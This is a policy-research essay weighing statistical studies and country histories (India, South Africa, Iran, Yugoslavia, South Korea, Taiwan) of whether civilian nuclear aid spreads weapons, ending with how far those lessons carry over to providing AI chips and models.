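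Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000, and three of them (Israel, China and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance. Fuhrmann, using Kroenig's data, counts 12 countries that had received it since 1950. So a quarter of the recipients acquired a bomb, compared with about 3% of other countries. That comparison exaggerates the effect of the assistance, because a government that seeks a reprocessing plant is already more likely than most to want a bomb. Kroenig still finds an effect in the full analysis, which controls for other causes. Still, most states with the sensitive technology do not build a weapon. Between 1939 and 2012, 31 countries had some ability to enrich or reprocess, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today.

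When Fuhrmann puts sensitive assistance and ordinary agreements into the same model, both raise the hazard of acquiring a bomb. Sensitive assistance multiplies it by nearly eight with Singh and Way's dates and by five to six with the others. By these estimates, receiving sensitive assistance has about the same effect as signing 17 to 22 ordinary agreements. The effect of sensitive assistance on starting a programme appears in one version of the model but not in others. Fuhrmann concludes that sensitive assistance matters more for finishing a bomb than for deciding to build one. That fits the opportunity mechanism, because a reprocessing plant removes one of the hardest technical steps.

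Kroenig and Fuhrmann disagree about ordinary civilian aid, where Kroenig finds no effect. Fuhrmann suggests that this may be due to the way Kroenig measures it. Kroenig records only whether a state has received help building a research or power reactor, so a state that got one small reactor in 1960 is coded the same as one that has been importing equipment and training for 30 years. If the effect of aid accumulates, that measure will miss it. The running total can capture it, but using it means assuming that the twentieth agreement matters as much as the first. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) responded to Fuhrmann's claim that peaceful agreements spread weapons in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, published in *International Security*, where his article had also appeared.

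Brown and Kaplow (2014) studied the IAEA's technical aid, which includes help with nuclear techniques in medicine and farming. According to Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, they found the link to weapons in aid for the fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to dealing with used fuel. Fuel-cycle aid is a broader category than Kroenig's sensitive assistance but much narrower than Fuhrmann's agreements. A provider acting on this finding could keep funding radiotherapy and be much more careful about fuel processing.

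### Why power reactors may not lead to bombs

In his own study, Miller looks at the reactors states built instead of the agreements they signed. He counts a state as having a nuclear energy programme if it has a power reactor in operation or under construction. Using data from 1954 to 2000, he tests whether having such a reactor in one year is associated with starting a weapons programme in the next.

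States with an operating reactor started weapons programmes slightly less often than states without one, at 0.17% a year against 0.25%. When Miller also counts reactors under construction, the states with reactors started programmes more often, at 0.51% a year against 0.20%. But these percentages rest on very few cases, with four weapons programmes behind the 0.51% and 11 behind the 0.20%.

Miller then fits nine models, using three measures of energy programmes and three sets of controls. In seven of them, energy programmes are associated with a lower likelihood of weapons programmes, but none of the nine estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero. The strongest positive association comes from a model with almost no controls, and it weakens considerably if he drops Iran, whose reactor project was dormant when its weapons programme began. After he controls for wealth and industry,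 states with a reactor in operation or under construction have 40% higher odds of starting a weapons programme. An industrial economy raises the odds about sevenfold.

These results are too uncertain to show that reactors are harmless. A rough calculation from the four and 11 cases gives a 95% range of about 0.8 to 8 for the odds ratio, so the true effect could be a small reduction in the odds or an eightfold increase. Miller acknowledges that his tests have limited statistical power, but notes that most of his estimates are small and negative, whereas a strong danger should have produced large positive ones. He adds that scholars have reported more than 30 statistically significant predictors of proliferation, so failing to find one that nearly everyone expected is notable.

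The history of individual programmes supports him more clearly. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries had energy programmes and never pursued a bomb. Of the 17 that pursued one after 1954, only five had begun an energy programme first, and only Argentina already had a reactor running. Energy programmes also made little difference to success among those 17. Four of the nine states with an energy programme acquired a bomb, compared with three of the eight without one. North Korea is hard to classify, and counting it among the states with an energy programme changes the success rates to 50% and about 29%. In other lists of weapons programmes, the gap is smaller or the states without reactors succeeded more often.

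Miller proposes two political reasons why extra technical capacity might not lead to more bombs. First, a state with an energy programme buys equipment from foreign companies, builds large visible plants and usually accepts inspectors, so other governments are more likely to discover a secret weapons project. Second, sanctions would do more harm, because a country that imports its reactor fuel risks losing electricity if it pursues a bomb. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Eleven of those 12 belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members ask customers to accept inspections and promise peaceful use.

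This is the best statistical support for the idea that a recipient's dependence on its supplier can offset the capacity it gains, but the support is indirect. Miller describes his evidence for the two restraints as preliminary, and a small difference between states with and without reactors could have other causes. The restraint also depends on what the state receives. An enrichment plant makes a country less dependent on its supplier, because the country can make its own fuel, and the plant can also produce bomb material.

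### How Miller and Fuhrmann could both be right

Miller points out that more than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements to cooperate on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. These countries had access to foreign knowledge and research equipment, yet never came to depend on imported fuel for their electricity.

Five of them (Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria) are among the seven states that Miller lists as pursuing a bomb without an energy programme. The overlap suggests that aid could be most dangerous when it teaches skills without creating much dependence. Five countries are too few to establish that, and some of the agreements may have come after the decision to seek a bomb. But the idea would explain why studies that count agreements find a danger that studies that count reactors do not. Miller limits his conclusion to energy programmes. He thinks it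 close to a tautology that nuclear knowledge in general helps proliferation, since nobody can build a bomb without some.

Fuhrmann and Miller agree that a state's own industry matters more than the aid they measure. Fuhrmann estimates that an industrial economy makes a state three to four times as likely to start a programme, and Miller estimates a larger effect. Miller reports that Jo and Gartzke (2007) also found that states with more latent capacity, such as uranium deposits, nuclear scientists and chemical engineers, are more likely to pursue or acquire weapons. So capacity seems to make leaving more likely. It is much less certain how much of that capacity comes from aid, and industrial states may differ from others in ways that none of these studies measures.

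### Aid that does not build capacity

Hymans (2011) reports in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation* that Bleek (2010) used the same general method as Fuhrmann but confirmed neither Fuhrmann's result nor Kroenig's. In some of Bleek's models, states that received civilian aid were significantly less likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Bleek did not believe that aid could have this effect and suspected that he had left out some other cause. Montgomery obtained a similar result in *Stop Helping Me* and was readier to accept it. His explanation was that nuclear assistance can hinder nuclear programmes.

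Hymans thinks most research on proliferation assumes that the recipient gets whatever the supplier gives. Research on technology transfer found long ago that this is often wrong. Suppliers may be unable or unwilling to pass on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain by doing the work themselves, and equipment may then sit idle or work badly. How much a recipient gains depends on its absorptive capacity, its organisational and technical ability to turn outside help into its own skills. Montgomery stresses this problem. Kroenig thinks the need for tacit knowledge is what makes sensitive assistance valuable, because experienced foreigners can supply the missing skill in person. They could both be right if some suppliers send only machinery and others send people who stay until it works.

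Hymans adds that aid can make scientists harder to keep. Foreign training and contacts give them other places to work, and they may object or leave if their government wants them to spend years on a secret weapon. His example is Yugoslavia, whose nuclear programme collapsed despite generous foreign help. Training would then improve individuals' skills without adding as much to the state's capacity. The effect should be weaker where the government can offer scientists good careers at home or stop them from emigrating.

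The negative results weaken Fuhrmann's claim that all kinds of aid increase the danger, because scholars using similar methods on the same few weapons programmes have reached opposite conclusions. They don't show that aid reliably prevents proliferation. If aid helps some recipients and hinders others, the average effect will depend on which countries and years a researcher includes. A provider is better placed than a researcher because it can judge whether a particular recipient's institutions could absorb the help.

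### Who gets aid in the first place

Aid and weapons programmes could also be correlated because states that want weapons seek aid. A government that wants a bomb may ask for a research reactor and describe it as peaceful. Fuhrmann's own thesis contains evidence for this explanation, as states already pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely than other states to receive nuclear technology, and states that had legally renounced such weapons were less likely to receive it.

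Suppliers' choices create the same difficulty. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), Fuhrmann found that suppliers of civilian nuclear aid favour their allies and the enemies of their enemies, with little sign that concern about proliferation guides them. Kroenig found separately that sharing an enemy with a state also makes a supplier more likely to give it sensitive assistance. States with dangerous enemies have more reason to want a bomb, so a threat could cause both the aid and the weapons programme. Fuhrmann controls for rivalries and military disputes, but these are crude measures of how threatened a government feels.

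He takes two precautions against reverse causation. First, when he analyses which states start a programme, he removes each state from the data once it starts, so aid it obtains afterwards cannot affect the estimate. The data still include aid that a state sought while quietly considering a bomb, so he also estimates two equations together, one predicting how many agreements a state has and the other predicting whether it is pursuing weapons. The effect of agreements on the pursuit of weapons remains positive and statistically significant.

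The two-equation method works only if something affects the number of agreements without directly affecting the wish for a bomb. The price of oil may qualify, since expensive oil makes nuclear power more attractive to everyone. But Fuhrmann's equation for agreements also includes rivalry with a superpower, existing nuclear resources and membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which his equation for weapons omits. Any of these could plausibly influence a weapons decision directly. For example, a state with a superpower rival has reason to want a deterrent whether or not anyone sells it a reactor. The test therefore makes reverse causation a less convincing explanation for the result but does not rule it out.

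The finding about acquiring a bomb is more exposed to this problem. In that analysis, states stay in the data until they have a bomb, so the total includes agreements signed during a weapons programme. The data also include states that never tried to build one. If aid only encouraged states to start, without helping them finish, aided states would still be more likely to acquire a bomb. Fuhrmann's estimates for the two outcomes are nearly the same (11% and 12% with Singh and Way's dates), which is about what one would expect in that case. Miller avoids this confusion by comparing success rates among states that had already started a weapons programme, but the comparison has only 17 cases and measures energy programmes instead of agreements.

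### Agreements, transfers and dates

Fuhrmann counted agreements because states almost always sign one before trading nuclear technology and records of them exist. An agreement permits a transfer but does not show how much the recipient received. In his table of the 30 leading recipients up to 2000, Luxembourg has 63 agreements and India has 39. Pakistan and Israel, which both built bombs, have too few to appear. Taken literally, the model implies that Luxembourg's 63 agreements made it nearly 800 times as likely to start a weapons programme as an otherwise identical state with none. This is implausible and suggests that the estimate of 11% per agreement cannot hold for large totals.

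A better measure would record what the recipient gained, including how many engineers it trained, how much fuel it received and which plants it could run without foreign staff. These would also determine how much a benefit shortened breakout time. Counting agreements probably obscures differences between kinds of aid, which could hide a large effect of one kind or make a harmless kind look dangerous.

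The small number of weapons programmes would limit even a study with perfect data on transfers. Fuhrmann's main model uses about a dozen explanatory variables for roughly as many programme starts. With so few cases, a model can produce implausibly large estimates, such as the 16,200% increase in the hazard of acquiring a bomb for industrial states. The list of cases has also changed, because Way later revised the Singh and Way list. The version Miller uses adds Australia, Egypt, Syria and Taiwan to the 13 countries Fuhrmann took from the original.

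Changing the start date of a weapons programme can even reverse the apparent order of cause and effect. France agreed to nuclear cooperation with Iraq in 1974, and Italy followed in 1975. Singh and Way date Iraq's weapons programme from 1982, after both agreements, so the aid might have encouraged it. Jo and Gartzke date it from 1973, which would mean Iraq was already seeking a bomb when it signed. Choosing between those dates requires examining what Iraqi officials had decided and what they asked their suppliers for.

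## Country histories of nuclear aid

Country histories can show what a recipient's officials asked for, what skills they already had and what they did when supplies stopped. Researchers can also use them to guess what each country would have done without the aid, though nobody can test such guesses.

India and South Africa built bombs after receiving civilian nuclear aid. In Iran, a hostile government inherited American equipment. Yugoslavia received a great deal of aid but never came close to building a bomb. South Korea and Taiwan gave up weapons work under American pressure.

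### India

In 1956 Canada and the United States completed a deal to supply India with a research reactor called CIRUS. Canada provided the reactor, and the United States provided the heavy water, which lets a reactor run on unenriched uranium. Such a reactor also produces plutonium. CIRUS started up in 1960, and India separated its first plutonium at a reprocessing plant in 1964.

Some of the knowledge behind that plant was American. Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) cites evidence that a US company, Vitro International, helped design the plant, apparently without needing a government licence. More than 1,000 Indian scientists also trained at American nuclear facilities between 1955 and 1974.

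The conditions on the aid were loose. India promised to use the reactor and heavy water only for peaceful purposes, according to Foreign Policy's *Dateline New Delhi* (1986). India refused international inspections of imported facilities and made separate arrangements with each supplier. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, describes Canada's safeguards (the checks meant to catch diversion to weapons) as minimal.

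The promise also left "peaceful" undefined, while the United States was promoting nuclear explosions for civil engineering. In November 1970 the US government warned India that using plutonium from their joint projects in any explosive would break their agreements. Indian officials replied that they did not intend to develop weapons but had wide scope to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose, according to Firstpost, an Indian news site. By 1972 Canada's nuclear regulator believed that India could easily divert enough material for a first device and report it as scrap or processing losses, as Schneider wrote in *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (1974), a US diplomatic cable.

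India exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974 and called the explosion peaceful. The test surprised the United States, partly because its intelligence agencies had not been looking for signs of one, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Post-Mortem on 1974 Indian Test Criticized Intelligence Community Performance* (2011).

The plutonium in the device came from CIRUS, and Gheorghe judges that the reactor and the American reprocessing technology were both essential to the test. She attributes India's desire for a bomb mainly to fear of China, which tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964, and not to the reactor or the technology.

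If Canada had refused, India would probably have lost only a few years, because it had other offers. In 1951 France had proposed building India a reactor, and in 1955 Britain supplied the design for India's first research reactor. American analysts conceded that India might have bought its heavy water elsewhere if it had not needed it so early. A joint refusal by all the suppliers would have delayed India far longer, because it would have had to design a plutonium-producing reactor and make heavy water by itself.

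Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India after India's 1974 test, but the CIRUS reactor kept running until 2010. India remained short of heavy water, which most of its reactors still needed in 1986. Foreign Policy considered it as essential to an Indian bomb then as it had been in 1974. The suppliers could not take back the reactor or the training, so their remaining leverage was India's need for heavy water.

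### South Africa

Aid to South Africa came with stricter conditions. Under a 1957 agreement, the United States supplied a research reactor called SAFARI-1, which opened in 1965, and about 100 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium to fuel it over the next ten years. IAEA inspectors monitored both the reactor and the fuel. The United States and several European countries also trained South African nuclear staff.

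The material for South Africa's bombs came instead from the Y-Plant, a pilot enrichment plant that was closed to inspectors. A 1994 history by the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, traces the project to a small warehouse in central Pretoria, where scientists had enriched uranium on a laboratory scale by the end of 1967. The Y-Plant produced its first highly enriched uranium in 1978 and had made enough for one device by late 1979. South Africa eventually built six bombs and part of a seventh.

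The aid helped mainly by training scientists. When the South African government approved a nuclear research programme in 1959, it had hardly anyone with academic training in nuclear physics, so it sent its scientists abroad. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program* (Pabian, 1995) reports that in 1976 the programme's founder, A. J. A. Roux, credited its progress "in large measure to the training and assistance" of the United States. Roux was not a neutral witness, because Washington had just cut off his reactor fuel and he had reason to remind Americans of the old partnership.

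Participants in the enrichment project and Western government experts, however, attributed the Y-Plant's success mainly to the skill and initiative of its own staff, who went through years of trial and error. For example, when the staff could not buy a foreign seal for the point where a spinning shaft entered a compressor, they developed their own. Both accounts can be true, because foreign laboratories taught South Africans the basics of nuclear science, and South Africans then worked out an enrichment process that no foreigner had taught them. They also had the support of an industrial economy and a government that kept funding them through their failures.

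When members of the US Congress objected to the fuel shipments, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger expressed "full confidence" that safeguards would prevent any diversion of the material, according to the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute. Inspectors could weigh and count the fuel he was referring to, but they had no similar way to check what trained engineers did with their knowledge, so safeguards could do little to control it.

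In 1975 the United States suspended the fuel shipments, as Congress wanted. A 1978 American law then blocked fuel for Koeberg, a nuclear power station that a French group was building near Cape Town. South Africa responded by making its own fuel. The Y-Plant produced fuel for SAFARI-1, and the government built a second enrichment plant and a fuel factory to supply Koeberg. Pabian says South Africa would not otherwise have needed those two facilities. He adds that the United States had almost no direct involvement in South Africa's nuclear programme after 1976, and so almost no leverage over it.

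Dependence did restrain South Africa once. In August 1977 Soviet and then American intelligence discovered that it was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. France's foreign minister warned of "grave consequences", which implied that France might cancel the Koeberg reactors. South Africa closed the site within weeks but continued to build bombs.

Pabian thinks that South Africa could have made its bomb, a simple design that fires one piece of uranium into another, even under the export controls of the mid-1990s. He thinks the controls would have seriously hampered the enrichment plant, though, if they had existed before its construction. His argument concerns equipment, but a lack of foreign training would also have slowed the work. President F. W. de Klerk ordered an end to the programme soon after he took office in 1989, so a delay of about ten years might have meant that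 South Africa never had an arsenal to dismantle.

### Iran

The United States gave Iran nuclear aid from 1957 to 1979, when the two countries were allies. Fuhrmann's *Guest Post: Iran's Nuclear Program*, for the Council on Foreign Relations, lists a research reactor in Tehran, enriched uranium to fuel it, and hot cells, which are shielded chambers where technicians can handle radioactive material and separate plutonium. The United States wanted to strengthen the alliance and influence Iran's policy on oil prices. It supplied all this for civilian use, and Iran joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970.

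The relationship also included training. In the mid-1970s the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a special master's programme for Iranian nuclear engineers. Some of Iran's foreign-trained scientists never went home after the 1979 revolution, but others served the new government. Ali Akbar Salehi, who earned a doctorate in nuclear engineering at MIT in 1977, later headed Iran's atomic energy organisation.

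The revolution replaced the Shah with a government hostile to the United States, which kept the reactor. Between 1988 and 1992, Iranian scientists secretly practised separating plutonium from material irradiated in it. In 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to nearly 20%, saying that the reactor needed fuel. As in South Africa, a reactor that depended on foreign fuel gave the government a civilian argument for making its own fuel.

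The American equipment was a minor part of the danger from Iran's programme. Iran's main route to a bomb was uranium enrichment, a technology Gheorghe attributes to Pakistan. Without the American aid, Iran would have had fewer experienced engineers and no reactor for its early experiments, but it could probably still have bought centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. When Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had a stock of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. The two countries attacked Iran again in February 2026.

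American officials who approved the reactor could assess the Shah's intentions and the strength of the alliance, but they could not know who would control the reactor in 1988. Leaders can face the same uncertainty about their own successors. De Klerk's government dismantled South Africa's nuclear weapons before the transition to majority rule, and Pabian infers that it must have worried about leaving them to a radical faction, black or white.

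### Yugoslavia

Yugoslavia's communist leader, Josip Broz Tito, wanted a nuclear programme from the late 1940s and got help from both sides in the Cold War. The Soviet Union agreed in 1956 to build a heavy-water research reactor at Vinča, near Belgrade, and gave Yugoslavia ownership of the reactor's fuel without conditions. It also helped with a small training reactor. The United States offered a third reactor in 1960, along with $150,000 of equipment for a laboratory to extract plutonium. Norwegian engineers began teaching reprocessing in 1962, and by 1966 staff at Vinča had extracted their first small quantities of plutonium.

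Hymans thinks that this aid helped to ruin the programme by making its scientists harder to keep. He borrows a distinction from the economist Albert Hirschman, who observed that unhappy members of an organisation can stay loyal, complain or leave. International ties changed the price of each choice for Yugoslav scientists:

- **Loyalty cost more.** A physicist with a reputation abroad had to publish to keep it, and nobody can publish secret weapons research. Foreign colleagues also tended to regard such work as dishonourable.
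- **Complaining became safer.** A government would think twice before jailing someone with famous friends in other countries.
- **Leaving became easier.** Foreign laboratories already knew how good the visiting scientists were and could offer them jobs.

Ivan Supek, who founded the nuclear institute in Zagreb, objected to the nuclear commission's plans. He wanted to keep his staff out of weapons work and steered the institute towards theoretical physics. In 1955 the government ordered it to design a reactor that could produce plutonium, but the design made little progress. The following year Supek opposed importing the Soviet reactors. He used his fame abroad to make it hard for Aleksandar Ranković, the secret police chief who ran the commission, to remove him. He lost his post as director in 1958 but kept a seat on the commission's scientific council, where he continued to argue against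 its plans until 1962.

Many others left. Of the seven men who led the three main institutes during the programme's first decade, six had resigned by 1961, and four of those had left the country. The seventh followed in 1964. One departure could cause several more. After the founder of the institute in Ljubljana emigrated, his successor, a strict disciplinarian who was not a scientist, tried to stop the physicist Bogdan Povh from attending foreign conferences. Povh had never considered emigrating, but in 1962 he went to Germany on a tourist visa and stayed. He later directed a leading German institute for nuclear physics.

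Most of the 440 scientists whom Yugoslavia sent abroad for training in the 1950s came back. Hymans argues that the return rate is misleading, because many who returned had failed to find good positions in the West. Even a talented scientist who returned could both help and hinder a weapons programme. Dragoslav Popović turned down a permanent job in Norway, where he had published research on the type of uranium that bombs use. In 1961 he became the IAEA's director of safeguards, and he helped persuade Yugoslavia to accept inspections.

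The programme collapsed in the 1960s. The government halved its funding in 1966, and two years later French visitors reported that a fifth of Vinča's scientific staff were working abroad. Related industries also lost people whose skills a bomb programme needs. By 1970, 34% of the country's most highly qualified metallurgists worked abroad.

In 1974, a few weeks after India's nuclear test, Tito ordered his military and scientific leaders to build a bomb. Ivo Slaus, a physicist who attended the meeting, thought the order was either megalomania or a bluff. He and his colleagues agreed, and within a month Slaus had left for a research post at the US Naval Research Laboratory in Washington. The project had made essentially no progress when Tito died in 1980, and it ended in 1987.

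Hymans calls Yugoslavia a hard test of his theory for three reasons. It was a fairly advanced country with a growing economy, and in 1964 American officials named it among 11 states that could make nuclear weapons or soon would be able to. It received unusually generous aid when controls were weak, and it had a real interest in building a bomb. If aid ever helps a state overcome its weaknesses, it should have done so in Yugoslavia.

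Yugoslavia was an easier test in one respect, because Hymans expects international ties to do the most harm to badly managed programmes, and Yugoslavia's was very badly managed. He accepts that poor organisation was the main cause of the programme's failure, and he does not claim that Yugoslavia would have built a bomb without foreign aid. Other events make the effect of the ties hard to isolate. In 1961 an order from the top, apparently from Tito, stopped discussions about a reactor to produce bomb-grade plutonium. Around 1965 Yugoslavia opened its borders to emigration, so many scientists could have left even without the foreign ties.

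The best evidence for Hymans's view comes from before the aid arrived. The head of Norway's nuclear programme visited Yugoslavia in 1952 and was impressed by the scientists, their training of younger colleagues and the equipment they had built from scratch. He thought they lacked only the money to match his own successful programme. Without the aid, Yugoslavia would probably have had worse equipment but kept more of its best people. Those people would still have had to work for Ranković, so a bomb would still have been unlikely.

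Hymans exempts a few developing countries, such as India and China, from the argument because they have so many scientists that they can lose large numbers and still gain from the contacts and from those who return. He adds that India's nuclear programme was well organised. He thinks most developing countries resemble Yugoslavia more than India, but says only further case studies could confirm this. Emigrants can also bring technology home. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a company in the Netherlands in the 1970s and then returned with the centrifuge technology on which Pakistan's bomb programme relied.

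### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korean President Park Chung-hee sought at least the ability to build a nuclear bomb quickly because he feared losing American protection. In 1969 President Richard Nixon had told allies to do more for their own defence and had started to reduce US forces overseas. Park's government already had an American research reactor and had ordered an American power reactor. It then approached Canada for heavy-water reactors and France for a reprocessing plant, a combination much better suited to making plutonium. US analysts estimated that South Korea could have a weapon within ten years.

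The United States first offered an alternative, a reprocessing centre that several countries would share. When American officials realised that South Korea could use the offer to play suppliers against one another, they turned to the suppliers instead. France agreed to withdraw its plant in exchange for compensation. Canada threatened to withhold its reactors unless South Korea cancelled the French deal. The United States threatened to stop financing the power reactors it had already sold and to end all nuclear trade.

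South Korea began to back down in January 1976, and the French deal collapsed that year. In May, US Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld warned his South Korean counterpart that Washington would review the whole relationship if Seoul insisted on developing nuclear weapons. South Korean scientists carried out some enrichment experiments afterwards but could not make enough material for a bomb. By 1981 a new president, Chun Doo-hwan, had ended the effort.

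The threat to withdraw American protection was risky. South Korea had started the programme because it doubted that protection, and if it expected to lose it altogether, it might have tried to finish a bomb first. But without the French plant South Korea was years from a bomb, and it would have been exposed to North Korea in the meantime. If it had already owned a working reprocessing plant, the same threat could have pushed it towards a bomb.

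Taiwan also began its weapons work in response to a threat, China's 1964 nuclear test. Canada sold Taiwan a heavy-water research reactor that was very similar to CIRUS and started running in 1973. In 1976 and 1977 the United States made Taiwan give up its reprocessing work. Pabian writes that the United States backed this pressure with an implied threat to cut off nuclear fuel, or even military sales. Taiwan depended on the United States for both.

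Taiwan later resumed weapons research in secret. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute who had been informing the CIA, fled to the United States. The United States then made Taiwan shut down its research reactor. American officials had just as much leverage before Chang's reports, but they could use it only against work they knew about.

### When suppliers compete

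American leverage over South Korea depended on cooperation from France and Canada. Gheorghe argues that this kind of cooperation largely determines how far nuclear weapons spread. In her theory, suppliers want market share and buyers exploit that, while the great powers try to stop dangerous sales. A buyer with several possible suppliers can get lower prices, better equipment and weaker conditions. Its options grow quickly with the number of suppliers. With ten, it can form 210 different groups of four to bid against each other.

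India was particularly good at playing suppliers against one another. In 1955, while the United States was arranging to supply a reactor, Homi Bhabha, who ran India's nuclear programme, accepted an invitation to Moscow. Indian officials then kept the Americans guessing about what the Soviet Union had offered. They also made Western countries compete, until British officials worried that they were "running a bad third to the French and the Americans". Britain then offered India a better reactor than France had, with more control over it. Each supplier also believed that selling to India would give it some influence over India's actions, which made refusal look pointless.

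Competition can defeat a cautious supplier, as it did in Romania. In 1967 the Soviet Union offered Romania a power reactor on condition that it bought Soviet fuel and sent the used fuel back. This would have given Moscow considerable control, and Romania had told Soviet leaders the same year that it would probably build nuclear weapons if it could. But Romania could also ask Canada, Italy, Sweden, West Germany and the United States. Canada offered such generous terms that the head of its own reactor company asked, "Are we that desperate?" Romania signed for five Canadian reactors, which produce more plutonium than the Soviet type.

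The great powers can prevent this by forming a cartel, in which suppliers agree on what they will sell and on what terms. They formed one in 1975, after India's test, when the United States and the Soviet Union brought the main exporters into the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agreed to hold back enrichment and reprocessing plants. Gheorghe expects such a cartel to work best when one great power dominates, less well when two mild rivals share control, and worst when several great powers compete intensely.

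Her dates fit the theory. Seven of the ten states that have acquired nuclear weapons did so between 1945 and 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and only North Korea has since. But ten cases is a small sample, and other things changed in the same years. For instance, the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and many of the states most able to build a bomb had already done so.

South Korea is also weaker evidence of the cartel's influence than Gheorghe suggests. It began to retreat in the same month that the cartel adopted its first guidelines, and the decisive pressure came from the United States dealing directly with France and Canada. The case still supports her broader point that a supplier's threat works when other suppliers refuse to undercut it.

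A single supplier outside the group can undo its work. Gheorghe treats Iran and North Korea, which both obtained Pakistani enrichment technology, as rare exceptions. They were also among the countries that most worried the group's members. She expects more such cases as rivalry grows between the United States, China and Russia, and points to Saudi Arabia, which has sought reactors and enrichment technology from several competing suppliers.

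### What separated the outcomes

India and Yugoslavia offer the closest comparison of absorptive capacity. Both received a heavy-water research reactor and help with reprocessing, and produced their first plutonium only two years apart. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device, while Tito ordered work on a bomb at institutes that had already lost many of their best scientists. India had far more scientists and managed them better. South Africa had far fewer people than India, but it gave its returning scientists well-funded work and kept the project going long enough to succeed. A small country can therefore absorb aid if its institutions are good enough, and a provider can judge this fairly well in advance.

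Security threats are much harder to predict. The United States began training South African scientists in the late 1950s, but what most alarmed South Africa's leaders was the arrival of Cuban troops in Angola in 1975. By then the country had the scientists it needed and was commissioning the Y-Plant. India signed the agreement for the CIRUS reactor eight years before China's first nuclear test. In South Korea, the United States created much of the threat itself by reducing its protection of the country. A provider that gives lasting capacity only to states that feel safe is relying on them to keep feeling that way for decades.

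A change of government can make nuclear aid more or less dangerous. Iran's revolution turned a friendly recipient into a hostile one, but the fall of the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu in 1989 ended Romania's quiet effort to keep a bomb option open. Stable government was no safeguard in India or South Africa, where the Congress party and the National Party respectively governed from the start of the aid until after the first bomb. A provider has to consider what a reactor or a group of engineers would be worth to a government very different from the one that signed the agreement.

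A provider can do little about any of these conditions except control of supply. Taiwan and India had nearly the same type of reactor. The United States could stop Taiwan because Taiwan needed American weapons and fuel and had few alternatives, whereas India had kept alternatives. Such leverage can run out, as it did in South Africa. The threat of losing the Koeberg reactors helped stop a nuclear test in 1977, when South Africa still needed France to finish them. The fuel cut-off of 1975 gave South Africa a reason to make its own fuel and left the United States with little else to withhold.

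## How far the nuclear evidence applies to AI

Chips and models differ from reactors and uranium in ways that could make a capacity-building benefit either more or less dangerous. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in an online magazine, rejects the comparison for three reasons. First, AI is useful almost everywhere, whereas nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy. Second, no AI input is as easy to withhold as plutonium. Third, the value of AI rises gradually with its performance, whereas a state either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't. The commentary describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if outsiders cannot get the goods elsewhere.

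*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz replies to critics of the comparison that it can be useful even if AI and nuclear technology are not closely similar. Nuclear history supplies concepts and examples of failed policies to avoid, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. It is also useful to learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

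Her reply works better for some of the nuclear evidence than for the rest. Breakout time is a concept and the bargaining models don't depend on uranium, so both can apply to AI. But Fuhrmann's estimate of the risk from each cooperation agreement describes one technology in one half-century, and nobody should apply it to data centres. The country histories fall in between, and how much a provider can learn from them depends on which difference between nuclear technology and AI is at issue.

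### A moving frontier or a fixed limit

The AI frontier keeps advancing, whereas even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, as AI Frontiers points out. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a research group's dashboard, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continues and a provider donates exactly enough chips for one frontier training run, those chips will supply a fifth of what a frontier run needs after one year, and 4% after two. The provider would have to quintuple the recipient's stock every year to preserve the recipient's relative position.

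Because the AI frontier keeps moving, a single gift of chips is less dangerous than a reactor such as India's CIRUS, which ran for 50 years. Training for engineers probably loses its value more slowly than chips do, because engineers who stay in the field keep learning.

A state can be behind the frontier but still close to it. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been about four months behind since January 2026, although *How far behind are open models?* suggests that public tests understate their lag by almost a factor of two. The developers of these models have experienced staff and a lot of compute, so their record is a poor guide to how a recipient that starts with neither would do.

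An agreement can also stop the frontier from moving. If the provider freezes its own development too, or if the agreement forbids a fixed level of capability, donated chips narrow the gap and it stays narrower. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a regime in which states ban training runs above a set amount of compute and gather large clusters of chips into monitored data centres. Better algorithms would steadily reduce the compute needed for any given capability, so a recipient could eventually train a model that the limit was meant to prevent while staying under the limit. Barnett concludes that states would have to lower the limit as algorithms improved, and would probably have to restrict some AI research for restraint to last more than a few months.

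### Who gains when training gets cheaper

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why cheaper training can help a laggard without costing the leader its lead. In their model, a developer spends i dollars on compute. The price of hardware determines how many operations the money buys, f_h(i), and the quality of the algorithms determines how well the resulting model performs:

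p = f_a(f_h(i))

Hardware and algorithms both improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more actors can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same money buys a better model. The biggest spenders therefore reach new capabilities first, and they have advanced further by the time others match the previous year's frontier.

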